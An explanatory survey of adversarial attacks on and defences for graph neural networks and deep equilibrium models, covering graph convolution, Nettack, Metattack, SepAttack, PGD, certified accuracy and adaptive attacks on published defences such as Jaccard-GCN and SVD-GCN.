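# Adversarial robustness of graph neural networks and deep equilibrium models

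## Graph networks, equilibrium models and the attacks considered

A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by combining each item's data with its neighbours' data. A deep equilibrium model applies a single layer repeatedly until the output stops changing, then uses that output where an ordinary network would use the output of many stacked layers. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps its correct answers when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. Both kinds of network have very little adversarial robustness when they are trained in the ordinary way.

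Cora is a standard test network of 2,485 research papers and 5,069 citation links. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary graph network on Cora, then tried every possible change to a single link at every paper. Adding one false citation changed the predicted class of a paper with twelve links, even though every paper within two steps of it belonged to its own class. Adding a single link could change the predicted class of 79.57% of papers in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, a similar citation network. Removing a link could do so for only about 14% in each.

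Those are worst-case figures, because the search was exhaustive and ran on the trained model itself. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) also allowed one changed edge, but the attacker had to choose it using a substitute network. Six published attacks still flipped the predictions for between 26% and 32% of the target papers in Cora, which is poor robustness to a single changed edge. The targets were chosen to include well-connected papers and confident predictions, which are harder to overturn, so the choice of targets explains part of the gap from the worst-case figures.

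*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) describes a small equilibrium model that correctly classified a handwritten 7 from the MNIST set of digits. Changing each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white made the model classify the image as a 3. Larger models are also vulnerable. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) reports that one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 92.53% of the test images correctly before a routine ten-step attack and 0% after it.

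There were reasons to hope that both kinds of model would resist attacks better. A graph network bases each prediction on many nodes, which might dilute the effect of one bad edge, though Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, pointed out that the links between nodes could also spread the damage. An equilibrium model settles into a state that should pull nearby states back towards it, so one might expect a small disturbance to fade.

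*Harnessing Robust Statistics for Trustworthy AI* (Liu, 2025), an overview of Liu's own research, places defences for both architectures under one programme based on robust statistics. This field studies estimates that stay reliable when part of the data is corrupt. Some graph networks compute their output as a fixed point, so they belong to both families.

### One layer of a graph network

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. *EDoG* (2022), a study of how to detect malicious edges, describes Cora as a graph in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Every node has features and a label. In Cora, the features are 1,433 numbers that record which words the paper contains, and the label is the paper's topic. The seven topics that *GNNLens* (2020) lists for Cora-ML, a slightly larger version of the network, include neural networks, genetic algorithms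 and probabilistic methods. Node classification means predicting the labels of all nodes from the known labels of a few. In the usual setting, the training graph already includes the unlabelled nodes, with their features and edges.

Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and let $X$ hold one row of features per node. The graph convolutional layer of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, computes

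$$H=\sigma(\hat A X W),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so its own features count too. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links at each node, including the self-link. Training sets the weights $W$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the aggregation step, the layer multiplies by $\hat A$ to combine the features of each node's neighbours. The features of neighbour $u$ have weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ in node $v$'s sum, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two nodes' entries in $\tilde D$.

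Take four papers and two features: whether the text contains "neuron" and whether it contains "Bayesian". Papers 1 and 2 contain only "neuron", paper 3 contains both words, and paper 4 only "Bayesian". Papers 1, 2 and 3 all have links to one another, and paper 4 has none. Suppose $W$ gives "neuron" a weight of 1 towards the class neural networks, and "Bayesian" a weight of 2 towards probabilistic methods. Then

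$$\hat A X W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ 0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.67\\1&0.67\\1&0.67\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Paper 1 scores 1 for neural networks and 0.67 for probabilistic methods, so the layer assigns it to neural networks. Adding one citation between papers 1 and 4 gives paper 1 four links and paper 4 two, counting self-links. The weights in paper 1's sum become 0.25 for itself, 0.29 each for papers 2 and 3, and 0.35 for paper 4, which gets the largest weight because it has the fewest links. Paper 1's scores become 0.83 for neural networks and 1.28 for probabilistic methods, so the layer now assigns it to probabilistic methods, although its text has not changed.

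Experiments commonly stack two such layers, so a paper's predicted class depends on everything within two links of it.

Kipf and Welling compared their graph network with a multilayer perceptron that takes only a node's own features. On Cora, the graph network reached 81.5% accuracy and the perceptron 55.1%. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, they reached 79.0% and 71.4%. Edge changes cannot affect the perceptron, so if an attack on the edges pushes a graph network's accuracy below the perceptron's, the user would have done better to ignore the edges.

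### Equilibrium models and their solvers

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, define the output of the network as a state $z^*$ that satisfies

$$z^*=f(z^*,x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $f$ a single layer with trained weights. Such a state is a fixed point: $f$ maps it to itself. A final step, often a linear classifier, turns $z^*$ into a prediction.

The simplest way to find $z^*$ is to start from $z_0=0$ and compute $z_{n+1}=f(z_n,x)$ until two successive states differ by less than some tolerance or the iteration reaches a step limit. For example, if $f(z,x)=0.5z+x$ and $x=1$, the iteration gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the fixed point 2, where $0.5\cdot 2+1=2$. It converges because $f$ halves the distance between any two states. Convergence is not guaranteed for equilibrium models in general. Chen, Magron and colleagues used a monotone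 equilibrium model, a restricted form whose weights ensure that exactly one fixed point exists.

Practitioners mostly use faster solvers. Bai, Kolter and Koltun used Broyden's method, which looks for a root of $f(z,x)-z$ as Newton's method does, but saves computation by keeping a running approximation of the inverse derivative matrix. Anderson's method builds each new estimate from a weighted combination of the last several. Anderson's method has become popular because it needs less computation, according to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025).

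Training requires the gradient of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to the weights, and an attack requires its gradient with respect to the input. An ordinary network computes both by working backwards through the stored result of each layer. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) explains that an equilibrium model would have to store every iteration to do this, so memory use would grow with the number of iterations. Implicit differentiation avoids this storage because it needs only the fixed point, not the iterations that led to it. The equation $z^*=f(z^*,x)$ must hold before and after a small change in the input, and this determines how far $z^*$ moves. In the example, a change $dx$ in the input moves the fixed point by $dz=0.5\,dz+dx$, so $dz=2\,dx$.

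In a real model, $z$ has many entries and the same step becomes a system of linear equations, which is itself a fixed-point problem. Geng and Kolter (2023) solve it with the same kinds of solver in *TorchDEQ*, a software library for these models, and the memory needed does not depend on the number of steps. However, McCallum and colleagues stress that the gradient is only approximate, because the solver stops slightly short of the true fixed point, and that this often makes training unstable. An attack that uses the same gradient has the same error.

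Equilibrium models are competitive with stacked networks of similar size. On Wikitext-103, a language benchmark where lower scores are better, McCallum and colleagues list 24.0 for the original equilibrium model and 24.1 for a comparable 18-layer network. Their version of the equilibrium model, which computes exact gradients, scored 23.2.

### What the attacker may do

An evasion attack changes the data after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the model trains on the corrupted version. Poisoning is a natural threat for graphs because the nodes to classify are already present during training.

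The perturbation budget limits the size of the change, which for graphs is a count. Zügner and colleagues add up the altered edges and feature entries and require the total to stay below a chosen number. In their main experiments, they set this number separately for each target node, at the node's number of links plus two. This is a local budget, used for attacking one node at a time. A global budget covers the whole graph and is used for attacks on overall accuracy. For example, one setting in *EDoG* adds malicious edges amounting to 5% of the graph.

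Zügner and colleagues also required that the altered graph keep a similar distribution of link counts, and that any added words be ones that could plausibly appear with those already there. Under these limits, and with the network retrained after the attack, the share of target papers in Cora-ML that it classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. When the attacker could alter only five neighbours of the target, but not the target itself, the share fell to 0.67. Adding random links to papers of other classes lowered it to 0.61, so most of the drop in the direct attack came from choosing the changes well.

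What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as the attack budget. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing changes to the input on that model, and applying them to the real one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the model with its defence in place.

For images, the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the distance between the original and the altered input. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The same value of $\varepsilon$ allows attacks of different strength under the two distances. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$.

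The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If the image has left the permitted distance, move it back to the nearest permitted image.

To generate attacked images for training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues use ten PGD steps of 2/255 within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. PGD does not carry over directly to graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and cannot be changed in small steps. Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient for an edge often failed to predict the effect of adding or removing it, and sometimes had the wrong sign, so their attack computes the effect of each candidate change on a simplified network.

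### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered data. Robust accuracy is the share that remain correct under a particular attack. It can overstate a model's robustness, since a better attack might have found more errors. Certified accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct and come with a certificate, a guarantee that no change within the budget alters them. Some certificates are mathematical proofs, while others hold with a stated statistical confidence. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) computes statistical certificates from a model's predictions on noisy copies of an image.

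The true share of predictions that survive every permitted change lies between the certified and robust figures. Chen, Magron and colleagues measured both on the first 100 MNIST test images. The certified column gives the best of their three methods.

| Distance | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Certified | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 0.1 | 99% | 99% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
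| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.05 | 24% | 82% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.1 | 0% | 15% |

At the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget the two columns agree, so the number of robust images is known exactly. At 0.05, 58 images remain undecided because the attack found no error and the certification method found no proof of robustness. Certification is also slow. The best method took about 1,350 seconds per image for a model with 87 hidden units.

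## Why changed edges and features mislead a graph network

In the four-paper example above, one new neighbour changed the class of paper 1. The damage depends on how unusual the new neighbour is and how many neighbours the node already has.

### How far one neighbour can move the mean

Take a node with $d$ neighbours whose features have mean $m$, and add an edge to a node with features $x$. The mean moves by

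$$\frac{dm+x}{d+1}-m=\frac{x-m}{d+1}.$$

If the attacker can choose $x$ freely, one neighbour with extreme enough features can shift the mean by any amount. An attacker who can only add edges has to pick from the nodes already in the graph. This limits $x-m$ but gives little protection to a node with few links, because a new neighbour gets a third of the weight if the node already has two neighbours, compared with about 2% if it has fifty.

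The graph convolutional layer weights neighbours unequally, so a new neighbour with few links of its own has even more influence than it would under equal weights, as paper 4 did.

If the attacker adds $k$ edges to nodes with the same features $x$, the shift becomes $k(x-m)/(d+k)$. Zügner and colleagues allowed $d+2$ changes for a target with $d$ links. If the attacker uses them all to add such edges, the mean moves 75% of the way to $x$ when $d=1$, but only 50.5% of the way when $d=100$. Likewise, in their results, the network still classified only 0.3% of targets with one to five links correctly after the attack, compared with 5% of those with more than a hundred. Averaging need not explain all of this small difference, because the network was also more accurate on the well-connected targets before the attack (100% against 87.8%).

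### Aggregation as smoothing

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, describe graph convolution as an attempt to make linked nodes similar. The quantity it reduces is

$$S(F)=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $f_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $d_i$ is its number of links, counting the self-link. The matrix $F$ holds all the features. The gradient of $\tfrac12 S$ is $(I-\hat A)F$, so one gradient step of size 1 gives

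$$F-(I-\hat A)F=\hat AF.$$

This is exactly the aggregation step, so each layer takes one step towards making the features of linked nodes equal, up to scaling by degree.

The step is fragile because $S$ squares the difference in features across each edge. Each edge therefore pulls on a node in proportion to that difference, so a neighbour whose features differ ten times as much pulls ten times as hard. Genuine neighbours with similar features hardly pull at all. Several defences replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly.

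Hou and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated points. Most came from a normal distribution centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers came from one centred on (8, 8). If a fifth of the points are outliers, the mean of all the points lies at (1.6, 1.6) on average, even though four fifths of them come from the distribution centred on (0, 0).

### Homophily and the choice of edges

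*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists two explanations from earlier research for why attacks on graph networks succeed, which are that the networks use a weighted mean and that attacks make linked nodes less alike. The explanations fit together, since distant neighbours shift the mean the most and an attacker therefore needs neighbours unlike the node under attack.

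Citation networks show homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, because papers mostly cite others on their own topic. Homophily is why aggregation helps, but it also keeps the neighbours' mean $m$ close to the typical features of the node's class. An attacker can therefore easily find a node with a large $x-m$, since any paper from another class has one. Removing an existing neighbour with features $x$ moves the mean by $(m-x)/(d-1)$, which is small when that neighbour resembles the others. This fits the exhaustive search by Chen, Li and colleagues, in which adding a link succeeded far more often than removing one.

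*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves more generally that every effective edge attack on a homophilous graph lowers homophily, either by linking nodes of different classes or by cutting links within a class. Many changes that lower homophily, however, do no harm. In heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, an effective attack can raise or lower homophily, depending on the degrees of the target and of the node at the other end of the edge. A defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes therefore relies on homophily, which citation networks have but other graphs may lack.

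### Nettack and Metattack

Researchers know the 2018 attack of Zügner and colleagues as Nettack. It aims at one node at a time and works as follows:

1. Train a two-layer graph network without the nonlinear function, so that its class scores are simply $\hat A^2XW$.
2. For each permitted change to an edge or a word, compute how much the best wrong class would gain on the target's correct class.
3. Make the change with the largest gain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

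The real network then trains on the altered graph. Step 2 takes little compute because changing one edge alters few entries in the target's row of $\hat A^2$, and a short formula updates each entry.

Changing edges did more damage to the simplified network than changing words, but combining the two worked best and needed only about three changes to flip a prediction. The words that Nettack altered most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "probability" and "Bayesian". The attack also worked on models quite unlike the simplified network. DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node from the edges alone, correctly classified 82% of the targets on Cora-ML before the attack and 2% after it.

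Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, extended poisoning from single nodes to the accuracy of the whole network. Their attack, known as Metattack, has to solve a problem with another problem inside it:

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

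The attacker chooses an altered graph $\hat G$ within the budget, and the victim trains on it to obtain weights $\theta^*$. The attack loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trained network makes large errors. Since the attacker does not know the test nodes' labels, Metattack first predicts them with its own model and treats the predictions as correct.

There are too many combinations of edges to try them all. Metattack instead treats the graph as a training setting, like the learning rate, and differentiates the attack loss through 100 steps of training. This gives a score for every pair of nodes. The attack adds or removes the edge between the pair with the best score, then retrains the network and repeats.

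Changing 5% of the edges raised the error of a graph convolutional network from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer. On a network of political blogs, the error rose from 6.4% to 22.5%. After the change, the graph network did worse on Citeseer than a logistic regression that ignored the links and used only the papers' own features.

Most of Metattack's changes follow the pattern expected from homophily. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of them added an edge between classes and 15.3% removed an edge within a class. But this pattern alone does not make an attack strong. When Zügner and Günnemann made such changes at random, using all the true labels, the error on Cora-ML rose only to 18.0%. They also compared the edges Metattack added with ordinary ones by path length, centrality and degree, and found only a slight tendency to connect nodes that were far apart and had few links. Their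 study left open why these particular edges are so harmful.

Metattack does most of its damage during training, when the network learns bad weights from shifted means. Shifted means at prediction time explain little of the damage. Zügner and Günnemann applied weights trained on the clean graph to a graph in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. When they applied weights trained on the poisoned graph to the clean graph, accuracy was only about 0.5.

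### The best way to change features

An attacker may also leave the edges alone and alter the features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, asked how someone who can alter every node should spread a limited change so that the network's outputs move as far as possible. The exact problem is intractable, so they simplified it in two ways. They removed the nonlinear function, and they allowed fractional changes to features. For a network with $L$ layers, a change $\Delta X$ then moves the outputs by $\hat A^L\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of all the layers' weights. The simplified problem is

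$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma.$$

The constraint limits the sum of the squared changes. If features can only flip between 0 and 1, that sum equals the number of flips. The norm in the objective is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

Their Theorem 1 gives an exact solution for a connected graph:

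$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\,v\,w^\top,\qquad v_i=\frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j d_j}}.$$

Here $w$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ stretches most, and $d_i$ again includes the self-link. The solution has rank one, so every node's features move along the same line $w$ and only the amounts differ. The amounts depend only on the graph, and the direction depends only on the weights. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle and the attack SepAttack.

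The square roots come from the aggregation matrix. When $\hat A$ acts on a vector with entries $\sqrt{d_j}$, node $i$ receives $\sqrt{d_j}/\sqrt{d_id_j}=1/\sqrt{d_i}$ from each of the $d_i$ nodes linked to it, including itself. The total is $\sqrt{d_i}$, so this pattern passes through any number of layers unchanged. Every pattern at right angles to it shrinks. Using part of the budget on another pattern, or on a feature direction that $W$ stretches less, would have less effect.

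In the four-paper graph with the false citation, the link counts are 4, 3, 3 and 2. The weights were 1 for "neuron" and 2 for "Bayesian", so $w$ points entirely along "Bayesian". With $\gamma=1$, the best attack raises that feature by 0.58 in paper 1, by 0.50 in papers 2 and 3, and by 0.41 in paper 4. After aggregation and weighting, the four scores for probabilistic methods rise by 1.15, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.82.

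Mafi and colleagues then tested the formula on an ordinary two-layer network with its nonlinear function restored. They also replaced each factor in turn with a random vector, and ran a 40-step PGD attack with the same budget on the features. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for a change with a total Euclidean length of 10.

| Network | Features | Degree factor only | Weight factor only | Both factors | PGD |
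|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | binary | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 0.1 | 11.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The attack needs both factors, but the table overstates the benefit of the degree rule. A random vector raises the features of some nodes and lowers those of others, so the changes largely cancel when the network combines neighbours' features. When Mafi and colleagues changed all nodes by the same amount along $w$, the attack lost only 3 to 10 points. Most of the benefit of $v$ therefore comes from changing every node in the same direction, and weighting by degree adds a modest amount.

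PGD did more damage than the formula on all four citation networks, so the formula does not always give the strongest attack on a real network. On three small networks of web pages, where fewer than 30% of links join pages of the same class, the formula caused 6.5 to 11.9 points more errors, on average, than the best gradient attack. The theorem does not cover those three networks, because its proof needs the aggregation matrix to have a largest eigenvalue of 1, and Mafi and colleagues report values above 2.

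### What the linear network leaves out

The usual nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero, so raising a feature and lowering it by the same amount can have quite different effects. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so Mafi and colleagues try both signs of the change and keep the more harmful one.

The maximum for the linear network is not, in general, an upper limit on what an attack can do to the real one, although they state that it is. Consider a single node with one feature $x$ and two hidden units, which compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$. If the last layer adds them, the output is $|x|$, and changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. Without the nonlinear function, the units compute $x$ and $-x$, which cancel, so the output is always 0 and no attack appears to have any effect. The theorem is correct for the linear problem, but it gives no guarantee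 for the network that people use.

### Speed and transfer

For an attack on a single paper, the graph factor becomes a column of $\hat A^L$, which measures how strongly each node's features reach the target. The weight factor becomes the direction that most favours the best wrong class over the correct one. Mafi and colleagues rounded this version to whole word changes and compared it with Nettack on 40 papers per network. With five changes to the target's own words, SepAttack flipped 23.0% of predictions on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer, compared with 19.5% and 10.5% for Nettack. SepAttack was about 70 times faster on Cora, taking 5 milliseconds per target against Nettack's 352, and about 35 times faster on Citeseer.

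This comparison does not test the degree rule. If the attacker may alter only the target, the graph factor has a single entry and does not affect how the words are ranked. Both methods should then rank the words in the same order, because each word acts independently in a linear network. The difference in success more likely comes from the set-up. SepAttack uses the weights of the network under attack, while Nettack normally trains a substitute and rejects words that would look out of place.

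Mafi and colleagues also computed the whole-graph attack on one network and applied it to four other designs of graph network. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, which have continuous features, the attack was 97.5% to 103.8% as effective as on the original network. On Cora and Citeseer, which have binary features and where the direction $w$ differs more between designs, it was 20% to 73% as effective. PGD transferred about equally well on the continuous features and better on the binary ones, where it was 64% to 92% as effective. Sharing the same link counts is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer.

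As a defence, they trained networks to keep their outputs stable under SepAttack. On Cora, using a different data split from the one in the table, accuracy under the attack rose from 16.0% to 41.3%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point. On Pubmed, accuracy under the attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the defence against adaptive attacks along other directions.

### Why degree matters in opposite ways

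Well-connected nodes were slightly harder for Nettack to flip, and they were also among the harder targets in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues. The attack in Theorem 1, however, perturbs these nodes the most. The results are compatible because the attacks change different things and have different goals.

An edge attack on one node works through what flows into it. A new neighbour $u$ with features $x$ contributes $x/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ to the target $v$, and this shrinks as the target's link count $d_v$ grows. The feature attack in Theorem 1 has no particular target. It counts movement anywhere in the graph, so it favours nodes from which a change flows out widely. A change of size $\delta$ at node $u$ adds $\delta/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ to each of the $d_u$ nodes it reaches. If those nodes all have link count $k$, the contributions add up to

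$$d_u\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{d_uk}}=\delta\sqrt{\frac{d_u}{k}},$$

which grows with $d_u$. A hub can be hard to misclassify and still be the best place from which to disturb other nodes. The theorem also measures how far the outputs move, not how many predictions change, so it may spend budget on papers whose predicted class stays the same.

### Several layers

Each layer carries a change one link further through the graph. Whether the change grows as it spreads depends mostly on the weights. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on this growth for networks that classify whole graphs. PAC-Bayesian analysis bounds a model's error on new data by studying how much its output changes when its weights are varied at random.

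Each layer in their network applies the aggregation matrix, one weight matrix and three nonlinear functions to the features it receives. Suppose that no nonlinear function stretches a difference by more than a factor $K$, and no weight matrix by more than $M$. A change in one layer's features then changes the next layer's features by at most a factor of

$$\tau=K^3M.$$

Over $l$ layers, their upper bound on the output's sensitivity to the weights contains the sum $1+\tau+\dots+\tau^{l-2}$. Going from three layers to six raises this sum from 3 to 31 if $\tau=2$, but only from 2 to 5 if $\tau=1$. Extra layers therefore raise the bound much more when the weights stretch their inputs ($\tau>1$).

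Aggregation does not appear in $\tau$ because $\hat A$ never stretches anything by more than a factor of 1. This agrees with the separation principle, in which the degree pattern passes through each layer at full strength and nothing grows. Message passing spreads a perturbation, and the weights amplify it. But this limit of 1 holds whether one edge has changed or the whole graph has been rewired. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, their analysis cannot distinguish one pattern of edge changes from another, so it does not explain why Metattack's edges do so much more harm than random ones.

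One response is to control the weights during training. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) linked robustness against feature attacks to orthonormal weight matrices, which have a stretch factor of 1. He also built a graph network that trains under this constraint. Scaling all the weights down would not help because, as Mafi and colleagues point out, it shrinks the effect of an attack and the gap between the class scores by the same proportion, so the same attack still changes the prediction.

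## How the robustness of a graph network is tested

Nettack and Metattack mostly link papers from different classes, so an obvious defence is to delete links between papers that have little in common. Jaccard-GCN, a much-cited defence from 2019, does this before training an ordinary graph convolutional network. It measures what two linked papers have in common by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. It deletes every link whose similarity does not exceed a threshold.

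The filter works well against a transfer attack, because the attack is computed on a network without the filter. It can work much less well against an adaptive attack, which is designed to get past the filter.

### Choosing edges that pass the filter

In the four-paper example, paper 1 contains only the word "neuron" and paper 4 only "Bayesian". They share no words, so the filter deletes the false citation between them and the network again classifies paper 1 correctly. An attacker who planned the attack on an undefended network would choose this citation, and the attack would fail because the filter removes it.

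Suppose the graph also contains a paper 5, which has both words and no links. An attacker who knows about the filter can link paper 1 to paper 5 instead of paper 4. Papers 1 and 5 share one word out of two, so their similarity is 0.5 and the filter keeps the link. Paper 1's scores become 1.18 for neural networks and 1.28 for probabilistic methods, so its class still changes. Any threshold strict enough to remove this false link would also remove paper 1's genuine link to paper 3, which has the same similarity. The filter does weaken the attack, since the wrong class now scores only 0.1 higher, compared with almost 0.5 higher when the link is to paper 4.

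Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attacked Jaccard-GCN in this way. They set the threshold at zero, so an added link had to join two papers with at least one word in common. They got a first version of the attack working in about half an hour. The node pairs the attack altered belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on an undefended model, so word overlap was a poor way to detect links between classes. On a citation network of about 170,000 papers, a similar filter gave some protection against a transfer attack, but the filtered model did slightly worse than the undefended one under an adaptive attack.

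### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach and found that almost none of the papers had used adaptive attacks. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences, including Jaccard-GCN, that covered the main approaches, usually taking the most cited of each kind.

| Defence | Approach |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training |
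| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the weights |
| GRAND | Trains on many copies of the data with some features randomly removed |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer |
| RGCN | Represents each node by a normal distribution and gives uncertain features less weight |
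| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted mean with a smooth version of the median |

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random data splits each. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 edges, and could change up to twice as many edges as the target node had. At each budget, the researchers ran several attacks and counted only the most harmful one. For comparison, they also transferred attacks computed on an undefended graph convolutional network to each defence. They tuned the defences and the undefended network to resist attack, so that poor settings would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

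The robustness score, which combines accuracy across attack budgets, was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than earlier papers had reported.

These results probably still overstate how much the defences help, because researchers have had years to refine attacks on the undefended network, whereas the adaptive attacks were new.

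SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 9% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges after training, which is lower than the roughly 14% expected from guessing at random among the seven classes. Changing 2.5% of the edges before training reduced its accuracy to 24%.

### Building an adaptive attack

SVD-GCN relies on the observation that the edges Nettack adds mostly affect the fine detail of the adjacency matrix. The defence keeps only the 50 strongest patterns in the matrix (its leading eigenvectors), so an attacker needs edges whose effect remains after this approximation.

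The usual way to find them would be to follow the gradient through the approximation, but that gradient is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a simpler formula while searching for edges. Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the leading eigenvectors of the clean matrix $A$, and let $\delta A$ be the attacker's changes. They used

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top.$$

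LRA stands for the low-rank approximation, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The number $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node $i$ the approximation keeps. If it is 0.9 for one node and 0.7 for another, an edge between them has a weight of 0.8 in the search. The leading eigenvectors have only a few large entries, which probably belong to well-connected nodes, and the attack did favour links between such nodes. The researchers then tested the altered graph on the complete defence, with the real approximation back in place. Getting the first version of this attack to work took about three days.

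Other defences needed different changes. GNNGuard measures the cosine similarity between the features of linked nodes in every layer and cuts links that score below 0.1. Cutting a link also removes the gradient that the attack needs to evaluate it, so the researchers moved the cutting step to a different point in the calculation. They also increased a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. Unusable gradients can make a defence look robust when it is not, a problem that also affects equilibrium models.

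The first attacks on ProGNN worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy. The researchers solved this by attacking several copies with different seeds. They also had the attacks maximise a loss that levels off once a prediction is wrong. The standard training loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so a global attack can waste its budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies.

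The best attack differed between defences. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, although most changes were still edge additions. When the researchers transferred global attacks between models, the attack designed for a model harmed it most in 15 of 16 cases.

Researchers published the altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, the defence SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test without the graphs designed to defeat it.

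### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues studied a less informed attacker, who has the training data but does not know which graph neural network or defence the victim uses. They tested six published attacks and one of their own against four undefended models and nine defended ones. The data were four citation networks, one of them with 169,343 papers, and two networks of Wikipedia pages. They trained models 453,461 times, and 78% of those runs were for choosing good settings.

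Choosing the settings carefully changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 19 points. Some models became easier to attack and others harder.

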